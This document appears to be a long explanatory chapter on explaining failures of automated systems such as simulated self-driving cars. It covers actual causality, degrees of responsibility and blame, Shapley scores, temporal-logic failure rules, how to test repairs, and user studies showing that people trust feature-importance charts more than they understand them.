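No single gust meets the second condition. The 9 cm and 5 cm gusts meet it together, and so do the 9 cm and 4 cm gusts, so each gust is part of a cause but not a cause by itself. Two older versions of the definition also let the analyst change other facts, for instance by supposing that the 5 cm gust never blew before asking whether the 9 cm gust mattered. Under those versions, each of the three gusts is a cause. All the versions give the same answer whenever a single change would have prevented the outcome.

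Halpern's argument for the newer version uses a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause, but if either alone was enough, only the two together are a cause. Shapley values give each event half the credit in both cases, as they did for the pairs of faults in the payment system.

### Sufficient explanations and responsibility

Let $N$ be the set of all recorded disturbances. Let $F(S) = 1$ if the same failure occurs in a replay that keeps the disturbances in $S$ and sets the rest to neutral values, and $F(S) = 0$ if it doesn't. A neutral value is a reference value that removes a disturbance or makes it as harmless as possible. A set $S$ is a sufficient explanation if

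$$F(S) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad F(T) = 0 \;\text{ for every } T \subsetneq S$$

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition to find a minimal set of pixels that keeps a classifier's label the same when everything else is masked. One image can have several such explanations. In a photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus", and so was a region around the front tyre together with a small piece of the rear one. The gusts also have two sufficient explanations: the 9 cm gust alone, and the 5 cm and 4 cm gusts together.

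Responsibility starts from the full run instead and asks how many disturbances the engineer would have to remove. A set $C$ is a minimal repair if removing all of it changes the outcome and removing only part of it does not:

$$F(N \setminus C) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad F(N \setminus T) = 1 \;\text{ for every } T \subsetneq C$$

The responsibility of disturbance $i$ is $1/|C|$, where $C$ is the smallest minimal repair that contains $i$. If no minimal repair contains $i$, its responsibility is zero. Without the minimality condition, an irrelevant disturbance could get a positive score just by being added to a repair that already worked.

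Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure in *Responsibility and Blame* to express degrees of causation. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, six supporters would have had to switch, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility. Niu and colleagues used a different measure, rescaled Shapley values, for the "degrees of responsibility" they gave to vehicles in a crash.

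Every minimal repair contains the 9 cm gust and one of the other two, so each gust has a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues also define sufficient responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains the element.

| Gust | Shapley value | Failure needed it | Enough alone | Responsibility | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
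| 5 cm | 1/6 | No | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 cm | 1/6 | No | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9 cm | 2/3 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley value and sufficient responsibility both rank the 9 cm gust first, while responsibility ranks all three disturbances equally. The engineer can infer from a responsibility of 1/2 that no single removal would have kept the vehicle in its lane, but can't infer this from the Shapley values. Neither responsibility nor the Shapley values show that every repair has to include the 9 cm gust.

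Chockler and Halpern also suggest using responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If a component has a responsibility of 1 for a system's success, the system depends on it. Designers want components to have low responsibility for success, because this indicates backups. Low responsibility for a failure is a bad sign, since it means other faults would still have caused the failure if that component had worked.

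### When the largest gust comes last

None of these calculations used the order in which the gusts arrived. Suppose they came in the order 5, 4 and 9 cm. The second gust brought the offset to 9 cm, so the vehicle had already left its lane when the third gust arrived. The third gust has the highest Shapley value, but it did not contribute to the departure.

Philosophers illustrate this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a model that records only who threw, the children are interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl solve this by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern's version of the definition then holds fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. Under that condition, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause and Billy's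 isn't.

The gust example needs two similar variables, one for whether the vehicle left its lane at the second gust (it did) and one for whether it left at the third (it did not, because it was already out). With the third-gust variable held at "no", removing either the 5 cm or the 4 cm gust keeps the vehicle in its lane. Each of these two gusts is now a cause on its own, with a responsibility of 1, while the 9 cm gust is not part of any cause.

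However, the calculation includes an impossible situation, in which a 9 cm gust strikes a vehicle that is still in its lane and the vehicle doesn't leave. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem for Billy, whose aim is supposed to be perfect. If the analyst rules out such situations, Suzy's responsibility drops to 1/2 because Billy's throw has to be removed as well, but Billy's responsibility stays at zero. The same holds for the gusts, so the late gust gets no responsibility either way.

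### A car on an obstructed track

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to a simulated self-driving car in LiteRacer, an open-source simulator. The car drives along a curved track with circular obstacles, and a neural network uses lidar images to control its acceleration and steering. The obstacles are the disturbances, and an obstacle's neutral value is its absence. The track's curve and width stay the same.

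Elimelech and colleagues found that applying the classifier definitions unchanged could give wrong explanations, because a car meets its obstacles one after another, while a classifier receives a whole image at once.

One problem is deciding what counts as the same failure. In one of Elimelech and colleagues' runs, the car still crashed after they removed the second obstacle, but it was a different crash. An engineer who records only "crashed" or "did not crash" would wrongly conclude that the remaining obstacles explain the original crash. Requiring an identical trajectory is too strict, because almost any change to the obstacles alters the path slightly. Elimelech and colleagues leave the grouping to the engineer and suggest sorting crashes by the obstacle the car hit.

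The other problem is obstacles that the car never saw. If the car crashes early, obstacles at the far end of the track can't have contributed, so the researchers allow only observed obstacles into an explanation. They still keep the unobserved ones in the causal model, because in a replay the car may take another path and reach them, which can stop a candidate set from reproducing the original crash.

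Recording the type of failure also solves the problem of the late gust without any extra variables. If "left the lane at the second gust" is one type and "left at the third gust" is another, the 9 cm gust alone no longer reproduces the failure, and the only sufficient explanation is the 5 cm and 4 cm gusts together. But a repair then only has to change the type of failure, so removing the 5 cm gust counts as one even though the vehicle still leaves its lane one gust later. A responsibility of 1 therefore means that a single removal would have prevented this particular failure, but the vehicle might still have failed in another way.

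The simpler of the paper's two algorithms replays every subset of the observed obstacles and keeps the smallest that reproduces the crash. The number of replays doubles with each extra obstacle. The other algorithm uses responsibility as a guide:

1. It removes random sets of obstacles, replays each case and notes which removals changed the type of crash.
2. It discards any set that contains a smaller successful one, and estimates each obstacle's responsibility from the sets that remain.
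3. It starts from a track without the observed obstacles and puts them back in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs.
4. As an option, it tests every subset of the obstacles it put back, to find the smallest that is enough.

The researchers tested both on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulation runs, including the random samples in step 1.

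| Obstacles | Every subset | Guided, step 4 included, 100 samples | Guided, step 4 included, 200 samples | Guided, step 4 omitted, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 205 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 206 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 207 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 207 |

The median explanation contained two or three obstacles, few enough to list in a sentence. The guided search with step 4 found the smallest possible explanation in every case. Without that step, the median size was 5 to 7.5 obstacles with 200 samples, so the explanations included obstacles that were not needed for the crash.

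Elimelech and colleagues conclude that the guided search with step 4 needs fewer runs than the exhaustive one. Their figures support this for 12 obstacles, and for 15 if the algorithm takes at least 200 samples. With six obstacles, trying every subset takes fewer runs. With 15 obstacles and only 100 samples, the ranking was so poor that the algorithm put back a median of 9.5 obstacles before the crash recurred, and testing all their subsets cancelled out the reduction in runs. Each row is based on eight crashes, so small differences mean little.

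These explanations only identify sets of disturbances that are sufficient for a failure. The paper suggests using the explanations to find dangerous parts of an environment and to generate new examples of rare failures. It leaves sets whose removal would eliminate a failure for later work, but says they may be more suitable for explaining the failure.

### Five obstacles that mattered and three that were enough

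Removing an obstacle completely is a drastic change, and it treats an obstacle that needed only a nudge like one that had to go altogether. In a follow-up, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, let obstacles move and take account of how far. Their distance-weighted responsibility is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{1 + d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the size of the smallest change to the layout that involves obstacle $i$ and alters the outcome. The change must be economical, meaning that no part of it could alter the outcome over a shorter distance. The paper describes ordinary responsibility as the special case in which the distance counts the changed obstacles. The ranking would indeed be the same, but the formula gives 1/2 instead of 1 to an obstacle whose removal is enough on its own.

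In the paper's main example, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents a crash, so all five have an ordinary responsibility of 1. But the only sufficient explanation is the set of obstacles 7, 8 and 9, which reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. This set excludes obstacles 0 and 5, even though removing either one prevents the crash.

This couldn't happen with the gusts, because adding a gust never prevents a failure. If obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were enough to cause a failure regardless of the other obstacles, removing obstacle 0 would make no difference. So some of the other obstacles must be able to prevent one.

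A simple layout would have this effect. Suppose obstacle 0 makes the car swerve half a metre to the left, obstacle 5 makes it swerve half a metre back to the right, and obstacles 7, 8 and 9 form a trap in the middle of the track. If both 0 and 5 are in place, or neither is, the car arrives in the middle and crashes. If only one is in place, the car passes the trap half a metre to the side.

| Obstacles on the track | Position at the trap | Same crash |
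|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 and the trap | Middle | Yes |
| 5 and the trap | Half a metre to the right | No |
| 0 and the trap | Half a metre to the left | No |
| The trap alone | Middle | Yes |

If the trap counts as one element and the reference is an empty track, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the trap and 1/6 each for obstacles 0 and 5. The gusts have the same values. But the vehicle in the wind needed two removals to stay in its lane, and this car needs only one. An engineer who has only the Shapley values can't tell which situation they are dealing with.

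In this layout, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are harmless when obstacle 5 is present and obstacle 0 is not, so an engineer also shouldn't read "7, 8 and 9 were enough" as a general warning about them.

Distance-weighted responsibility separates the five obstacles in the paper's example. The values, estimated from 200 random changes to the layout, are:

| Obstacle | Ordinary responsibility | Distance-weighted responsibility | Smallest change found |
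|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The last column follows from the formula. A small shift involving obstacle 8 avoided the crash, while the smallest successful change involving obstacle 0 was 16 times as large. The three top-ranked obstacles are also the ones in the sufficient explanation. This match is useful for the search but not guaranteed, because the score measures how easily the crash could have been avoided, whereas the explanation depends on what reproduces it. Yaacov and colleagues say they base the ranking on necessity mainly because crashes are rare among randomly altered layouts, which makes it much easier to find changes that avoid the crash than sets of obstacles that reproduce it.

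They tested the method on 12 types of track in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, another open-source driving simulator. For each type they collected 100 failures, 20 for each number of obstacles from 10 to 14. They used only runs in which the car observed every obstacle, so an exhaustive search would have to cover 1,024 subsets for 10 obstacles and 16,384 for 14. Both guided methods generally needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search, and the distance-weighted ranking consistently needed fewer than the ordinary one, often by a wide margin. Because the search checks each candidate with a replay, a poor ranking slows it down but doesn't invalidate its result.

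In another test, the researchers listed all the sufficient explanations for each failure, then went down the ranking one obstacle at a time and recorded what fraction of the explanations was complete after each one. They summarised these fractions as an area, which ranges from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The averages below are taken over all their published figures for the straight-line distance measure.

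| Simulator | Ordinary responsibility | Distance-weighted responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| MetaDrive | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The distance-weighted ranking scored higher in 74 of the 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles, and tied in the other. For a failure with a single explanation made up of three obstacles out of ten, a perfect ranking would score 0.7 and a random one about 0.18 on average. These reference scores change with the sizes of the explanations, but the ordinary ranking in LiteRacer was probably little better than chance. The distance-weighted ranking was clearly better but still far from perfect.

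The distance weighting may not account for all of the improvement, because the newer method also moves obstacles, while the older one removes them. Testing a version that moves obstacles without weighting by distance would show how much the weighting adds. The tests measure how quickly a computer finds explanations, but they don't show whether an engineer who reads one repairs the right thing.

### The simulator, the variables and the neutral state

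All of these results come from simulated replays, so they are subject to the simulator's errors. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the method may find a set of obstacles that reproduces the simulated crash but would not have reproduced the real one. Both papers also assume a fixed starting state and no chance events, so each set of obstacles either reproduces the crash or doesn't. With a noisy sensor, the same three obstacles might reproduce it in seven replays out of ten, and the definition doesn't cover that case. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) defines partial explanations, which need to meet the requirements only with high probability, but neither of the papers on cars uses them.

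The choice of variables limits what an explanation can contain. Elimelech and colleagues hold the track fixed, so it is an unstated part of every explanation. A bend that was too sharp for the car's speed could not appear in the list of obstacles, however much it contributed. The neural network is also fixed, so the list has no entry for the controller, and neither does the Shapley ranking of gusts.

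The variables must also be independent, meaning that removing one doesn't change the others. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues argue that this is true of images, since covering one pixel doesn't alter the next. It is also true of stationary obstacles, but not of other drivers, who react to the car.

Adding a variable to a model can change which events count as causes. In Halpern's forest fire example, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, and the two together are the cause. If the analyst adds a variable for "the match was dropped and there was no lightning" and makes the fire depend on it, the lightning becomes the only cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that the choice of variables shows what the analyst cares about. He also writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do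 is show that a definition is useful. An engineer who reports a cause should therefore also report the variables in the model.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which changes are permitted. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each block can only switch as a whole, the smaller one never makes a difference. If the larger block can split 4–4, the smaller one can decide the result and has a responsibility of 1/2. Allowing partial changes, as Yaacov and colleagues do for obstacles, can therefore create causes that a method based on removal would miss.

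The choice of neutral state has a similar influence. The calculations for the gusts took calm air as neutral. If the road is always breezy, the neutral value of each gust might instead be an ordinary push of 2 cm. Three ordinary pushes total 6 cm, so the vehicle stays in its lane in the neutral run. The 5 cm gust and two ordinary pushes total 9 cm, which is now enough to push the vehicle out of its lane. The only minimal repair is therefore to replace both the 9 cm gust and the 5 cm gust with ordinary pushes.

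| Gust | Enough alone, calm air | Responsibility, calm air | Enough alone, 2 cm pushes | Responsibility, 2 cm pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | No | 1/2 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 4 cm | No | 1/2 | No | 0 |
| 9 cm | Yes | 1/2 | Yes | 1/2 |

The 4 cm gust is part of a cause relative to calm air, but not relative to an ordinary day. If the ordinary pushes were 3 cm each, the vehicle would leave its lane in the neutral run. The sufficient explanation would then be the empty set, because the failure would occur without anything unusual.

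Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that a definition of causation needs an account of what is normal as well as equations describing how events depend on one another. A simulator contains the equations, but someone who knows the road has to specify what wind conditions are normal there.

### Causing a failure and being to blame for it

A gust can have a responsibility of 1 for a crash but can't be blamed for it, because blame applies to people and organisations and depends on what they knew.

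Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the responsibility that the agent would have expected its action to have for the outcome. The agent considers several possible situations $u$ before acting, each with a probability, and the formula averages over them:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{u} \Pr(u) \times \text{responsibility in } u$$

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought the live bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

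The degree of blame depends on whether the probabilities describe what someone believed or what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is zero. But a lawyer might argue that the danger is well documented and the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the degree of blame high.

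The same distinction applies to a maintenance team that puts off replacing a worn angle sensor. Suppose the sensor's error later turns out to have a responsibility of 1 for a crash. If the team believed there was a 2% chance of this, its degree of blame is 0.02. If the manufacturer's manual gave a 30% chance, its degree of blame relative to what it should have known is 0.3. The replays are the same in both cases, so analysing the run cannot show which figure applies.

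Chockler and Halpern say that neither measure captures moral responsibility, because both leave out the agent's intentions and options. The maintenance team might have had no spare sensor and an urgent medical delivery to make. An investigator would need to know that before judging the team, but the record of states, observations and actions does not include it.

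## From one explained failure to a claim about the system

Replays of a failed run support a causal explanation of that failure, such as "the pole fell mainly because of errors in the angle reading between steps 70 and 80". An engineer who reads this will usually want to conclude that the policy is vulnerable to late sensor noise and, after some work on the controller, that the problem is fixed. Replays of the original run don't support either of these broader claims.

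| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This run failed because of late sensor noise | Replays of this run with the noise changed |
| The system is vulnerable to late sensor noise | Failure rates in new runs with and without late noise, from many starting states |
| We have fixed it | The same new runs on the changed system, ordinary runs, and a fresh search for failures |

To test the second claim, the engineer draws new starting states and new noise, then compares runs that have angle errors at steps 70 to 80 with runs that have none. A third group has errors of the same size at steps 10 to 20, to check whether it matters that the errors come late. Suppose the pole falls in 20% of runs with late errors, 19% of runs with early errors and 1% of runs with none. The policy is then vulnerable to angle errors at any time, and the explained run happened to have its worst ones near the end.

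"Late" can also be a proxy for the cart's position. If the cart had drifted close to the end of its rail by step 70, it had little room left to correct. The same errors might then be harmless at step 70 if the cart were in the middle of the rail, and dangerous at step 10 if it were near the end. New runs that vary the cart's position and the timing of the errors separately would show which one matters.

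The noise in the new runs should come from a model of the real sensor. In an explained failure, a search algorithm has often picked the noise because that noise makes the policy fail, and repeating noise that extreme would show only that extreme noise is harmful.

### Averages over many decisions

Engineers also try to reach general claims by averaging feature scores over many decisions. They usually average the absolute values so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. The average still hides a feature that matters a great deal but only in rare cases.

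Suppose a car's braking demand is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead, which changes the demand by 0.5 m/s² in every decision compared with a reference gap. The second adds 6 m/s² when a vehicle in the next lane is moving sideways into the car's path, which happens in 10 of 10,000 recorded decisions. Because the two parts are added, each feature's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out effect.

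| Feature | Score in 9,990 ordinary decisions | Score in 10 emergencies | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sideways speed of the other vehicle | 0 | 6 | 0.006 |

The gap's average is 83 times as large as the sideways speed's. Removing the sideways speed to simplify the policy would change the average braking demand by only 0.006 m/s², but the car would lose its emergency braking in all ten emergencies.

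Reporting the largest score for each feature, or a separate average for each type of situation, would reveal the problem if the record contains an emergency. But if emergencies occur independently in one decision in 1,000, a record of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none. The real chance would be higher, because emergency decisions tend to come in clusters.

*ReShap* (2026) contains an extreme case. It reports mean absolute scores for three policies that play the Atari game RoadRunner. One policy took the same action throughout its recorded run, and all its features had negligible scores. Because the output never changed, there was no variation to attribute to the features. The scores don't show what the policy would do in states that the run never reached.

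Cui and colleagues (2022) used SHAP to explain a driving policy trained to follow another car. At each step the policy chose to go slower, keep its speed ("idle") or go faster. Its five features were the distance between the cars and the forward and sideways speeds of both. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) discusses the mean Shapley values for each action. The distance and the two forward speeds had the most influence on all three actions, and the sideways speeds had little. The paper concludes that the sideways speeds can be removed from the policy's inputs to simplify the model.

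This may be reasonable for a car that only ever follows another along a lane. But the averages would be small whether the policy always ignores sideways speed or needs it in one decision in a thousand, such as when the car ahead swerves. Atakishiyev and colleagues don't report testing a policy without the two features. That would require retraining the policy and then running it in situations where the car ahead changes lanes. Retraining is necessary because the scores describe only the existing policy.

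Averaging over failed runs can also mix different kinds of failure. If 50 cart-pole failures came entirely from late angle errors and another 50 entirely from early taps on the pole, each disturbance would get half the credit on average. Someone might conclude that the pole falls when both occur together, which happened in none of the 100 runs. The engineer needs to separate the two kinds of failure before summarising them.

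### Sorting failed runs into groups

Clustering can separate them by grouping similar runs. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, first discards near-duplicates, because an automated search can return many minor variations of one failure. It then converts each remaining run from a list of states and actions into a sequence of events between the tested car and the vehicle acting against it, and groups runs with similar sequences. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) looks for recurring types of failure in unlabelled records from systems already in use.

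Runs in the same cluster look alike but may have different causes. Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues point out in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* that a fault can spread through a system, so the misbehaviour may appear at a different time and in a different component. Two cars that leave the road on the same bend might have different faults, one in the camera and the other in the steering, and one camera fault might produce failures in several clusters. An engineer can check by replaying several runs from each cluster. If the same disturbances are responsible each time, the engineer has a better case for describing the cluster as one weakness.

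Some methods also give each group a readable description. *Signal Clustering Using Temporal Logics* (Bombara and Belta, 2017) sorts recordings with a tree of questions about how they change over time, so that each cluster corresponds to a temporal-logic formula. *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from the specification and lists the ways a run can violate it. One of its specifications required a simulated car with an automatic transmission to keep its speed below 90 and its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. Of 30 runs that violated it, 2 exceeded only the speed limit and 6 only the engine limit, so the other 22 must have exceeded both.

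The method can also distinguish the order of events. Of 30 failed runs of a fuel controller model, 11 fitted only the pattern in which the air-fuel ratio was too high and then too low, and none fitted only the reverse. Finer distinctions take more computing time because the number of classes grows exponentially with the number of time segments.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers use these counts to decide which components to inspect. But the counts depend on the randomly generated test inputs, so they don't show how common each violation would be on the road. The classes also describe what the car did wrong but not the disturbances that led to it.

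### Searching for a rule that produces failures

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search for a description of the disturbances themselves. They want a short temporal-logic rule such that runs that follow it are likely to fail and are also as probable as possible. The search has four steps:

1. Generate 1,000 random rules from a grammar that includes "always", "eventually", time intervals and comparisons.
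2. For each rule $\varphi$, sample $N$ sequences of disturbances that satisfy it, drawing everything the rule doesn't mention from the ordinary probability model, and simulate them.
3. Score the rule by the average probability of its sequences, counting those that don't end in failure as zero.
4. Keep, alter and combine the better rules, and repeat for 30 generations.

With $p(\mathbf{x}_i)$ for the probability of a sequence and $E$ for the set of sequences that end in failure, the score is

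$$\text{score}(\varphi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x}_i \in E\}$$

In one experiment, a simulated car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. The turning car starts 15 m from the centre of the junction at 9 m/s, and the oncoming car starts 29 m away at 10 m/s. Normally the first car completes its turn before the other arrives. At each time step of 0.18 seconds, the oncoming car can behave normally, speed up or slow down moderately or sharply, switch its turn signal, or change its mind about turning. The search returned this rule:

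$$\square_{[0,\,0.36]}\; a_{\text{maj}}$$

Under the rule, the oncoming car accelerates hard throughout the first 0.36 seconds. Of the simulated runs that followed the rule, 96.8% ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% in a baseline that chose all seven options equally often. The rule also pointed to a design flaw, because the turning car had judged the gap by the oncoming car's initial speed and hadn't anticipated the acceleration.

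The rule leaves out disturbances that made no difference. The baseline's failures contained many rare events unrelated to the collision, so an engineer would have had to work out which events mattered.

Some rules were less reliable. From a starting position further back, with the oncoming car at 29 m/s, the best rule was that the oncoming car signals a turn or brakes hard in the first two time steps. Only 16.4% of runs that matched it ended in a collision. That is about 90 times the baseline rate, but the explanation "the car crashes when the oncoming car signals or brakes" would still be false in five cases out of six.

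A second scenario shows that a claim about sensor noise can depend heavily on the noise model. A car approaches a crosswalk as a pedestrian steps out, and the car measures the pedestrian's position and velocity with some error. With small typical errors (0.2 m in position), the best rule mentioned only the pedestrian's acceleration. When Corso and Kochenderfer raised the typical position error to 1 m and doubled the velocity error, the best rule also included an error in the measured velocity. The car's software was the same in both cases. An engineer who saw only the first rule might think that sensor noise didn't matter, when the search had just found a more probable way to cause a crash.

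Every run that followed either crosswalk rule failed, but both rules set quantities to exact values, such as an acceleration along the road of 0.019 m/s². No real pedestrian would match that exactly. The engineer would have to widen the value to a range and measure the failure rate again before using the rule as a general description.

Each search also returns only its best rule, so it can miss a second, less probable weakness. Corso and Kochenderfer list better coverage of the possible disturbances as future work. Later research uses temporal logic to create tests as well as to describe failures. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), language models draft the specifications.

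### Why a rule is not a failure probability

The 96.8% figure is the probability of a collision if the oncoming car follows the rule. The overall probability of failure also depends on how often that happens, and on failures that the rule doesn't cover:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(\varphi)\,P(\text{fail} \mid \varphi) + P(\neg\varphi)\,P(\text{fail} \mid \neg\varphi)$$

In the left-turn model, a hard acceleration has an independent probability of 0.001 at each time step, so two in a row have a probability of one in a million. The table compares this rule with the one for another starting position, where the oncoming car is travelling at 20 m/s and the first car should wait for it to pass. In that case, the oncoming car signals a turn at the first time step but drives straight on.

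| What the oncoming car does | Collisions in runs that follow the rule | Probability of the rule | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates hard for two time steps | 96.8% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Signals a turn but drives straight on | 99.4% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The rules are almost equally reliable, but under this model the second type of collision is about a thousand times as probable once the cars are in the right starting position. An engineer with time for only one repair should probably address that type. To be more certain, they would need to know how often cars meet in each position and how often real drivers signal wrongly, since the model's round numbers look like assumptions.

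An explanation of one failed run contains even less of this information. The engineer chose the run because it failed, and its scores add up to its whole loss of robustness no matter how often such runs occur.

### Testing a repair

If an explanation has identified a real weakness, it should predict failures that nobody has simulated yet. This gives the engineer a way to test both the explanation and the repair:

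1. Before running anything, write down which new runs should fail and which should not. For the left turn, the engineer might predict collisions when the oncoming car starts a few metres nearer or further away and accelerates hard, but not when it accelerates gently.
2. Run both groups on the unchanged system. If the predicted failures don't occur, the explanation applied only to the original run and is a poor basis for a repair.
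3. Change the system and repeat the same runs, along with a large sample of ordinary ones to check that the change hasn't made anything else worse.
4. Search for failures again with the changed system in the simulation, using at least as much computation as the first search needed.

Replaying only the original failure is much quicker, but passing that replay is weak evidence that the weakness is gone. In the left-turn collision, the oncoming car only just reaches the turning car as it completes its turn. If the engineer made the turning car slightly quicker, it would probably get clear in time. But it would still assume that oncoming cars keep a steady speed, so the same crash could happen if the oncoming car accelerated for slightly longer. The search chose disturbances that made the old policy fail, so almost any change to the policy can prevent that particular failure without removing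 the weakness.

A repair can also follow the explanation too closely. If the car now checks for hard acceleration only during the first 0.36 seconds, it might pass every test based on the rule and still collide with another car that accelerates slightly later. Only the fresh search would find this, because it isn't limited to failures that fit the explanation.

Repeated searches take a lot of computation. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) notes that engineers validate a system many times while designing it, and proposes reusing what an algorithm learned in earlier searches to reduce the number of simulations. This makes step 4 more practical, but knowledge of the old system's failures may also steer the search towards weaknesses that the engineer has already repaired, so it would be sensible to run at least part of the search from scratch.

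If the new search finds no failures, how much that shows depends on the quality of the search. According to Corso and colleagues, engineers deem a system safe either when they have adequately explored the possible disturbances without finding a failure, or when they have estimated the probability of failure and found it acceptably low. The second approach is more informative about a repair because engineers can compare estimates from before and after the change.

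Suppose the car now brakes in the middle of its turn whenever an oncoming car speeds up. This might prevent the one-in-a-million collision but cause a rear-end collision once in 100,000 turns, which would make the turn more dangerous overall. The left-turn simulation contains only one other vehicle, the oncoming car, so no search within it could find the rear-end collision.

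## What people learn from these explanations

Only experiments with people can show whether readers learn anything useful from an explanation, even an accurate one. Researchers have measured four outcomes in such experiments, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example for a supervised self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear, useful or complete the explanation seems | "I see why it braked" |
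| Trust | Ratings of confidence in the system | "I would let it drive in the rain" |
| Prediction | The person's guess about the next action, compared with what the system does | Will it brake for the cyclist ahead? |
| Decision | Whether the person accepts correct outputs and steps in when the system is wrong | Does the supervisor take over in time? |

The explanation "the car braked mainly because the gap was short" may seem clear to passengers and make them trust the car more, but nobody could use it to predict what the car will do next. A program would print the same sentence for the earlier controllers A and B, which react in opposite ways when the gap shrinks by a metre.

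A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a good decision. A supervisor may predict that a car will change lanes but not know there is a motorcycle in its blind spot. Someone who understands nothing about the policy may still make good decisions by taking over whenever visibility is poor.

### Satisfied users of feature importance tools

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked 10 novices and 10 machine-learning experts to use three explanation tools in DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. The first tool ranks features by how much the model's performance drops when their values are shuffled. The second plots how the prediction changes with one feature, and the third, KernelSHAP, scores how much each feature contributed to a single prediction.

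At least 80% of participants completed each task, such as generating and interpreting a KernelSHAP chart. Participants gave median ratings of 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for the other six qualities, which included completeness and trust. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, who wanted more detail, but with ten people in each group the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

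Most of these results concern satisfaction and trust. The accuracy rating measures how accurate participants thought the explanations were. The paper also claims that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but every participant used them, so there was no comparison group.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found a wide gap between confidence and understanding. The researchers gave 11 data scientists a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five worked with SHAP charts, and six worked with charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the model itself from the curves.

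The researchers had tampered with the data to imitate common mistakes. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a program might do when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. Although the researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income, only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt or confusion about it. One participant accepted the spike with the words "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

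Only three participants noticed that the data contained education in two different forms. Duplication can split a feature's importance between the copies, as with the radar and the lidar. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they had about as much confidence in the explanations and were about as willing to deploy the model. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready for deployment.

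Some respondents also made up reasons for what they saw. One person who saw correct SHAP charts thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, because they are more likely to inherit assets. Language models add plausible mechanisms to a table of scores in much the same way, so a reader may not notice when a generated explanation includes a made-up reason.

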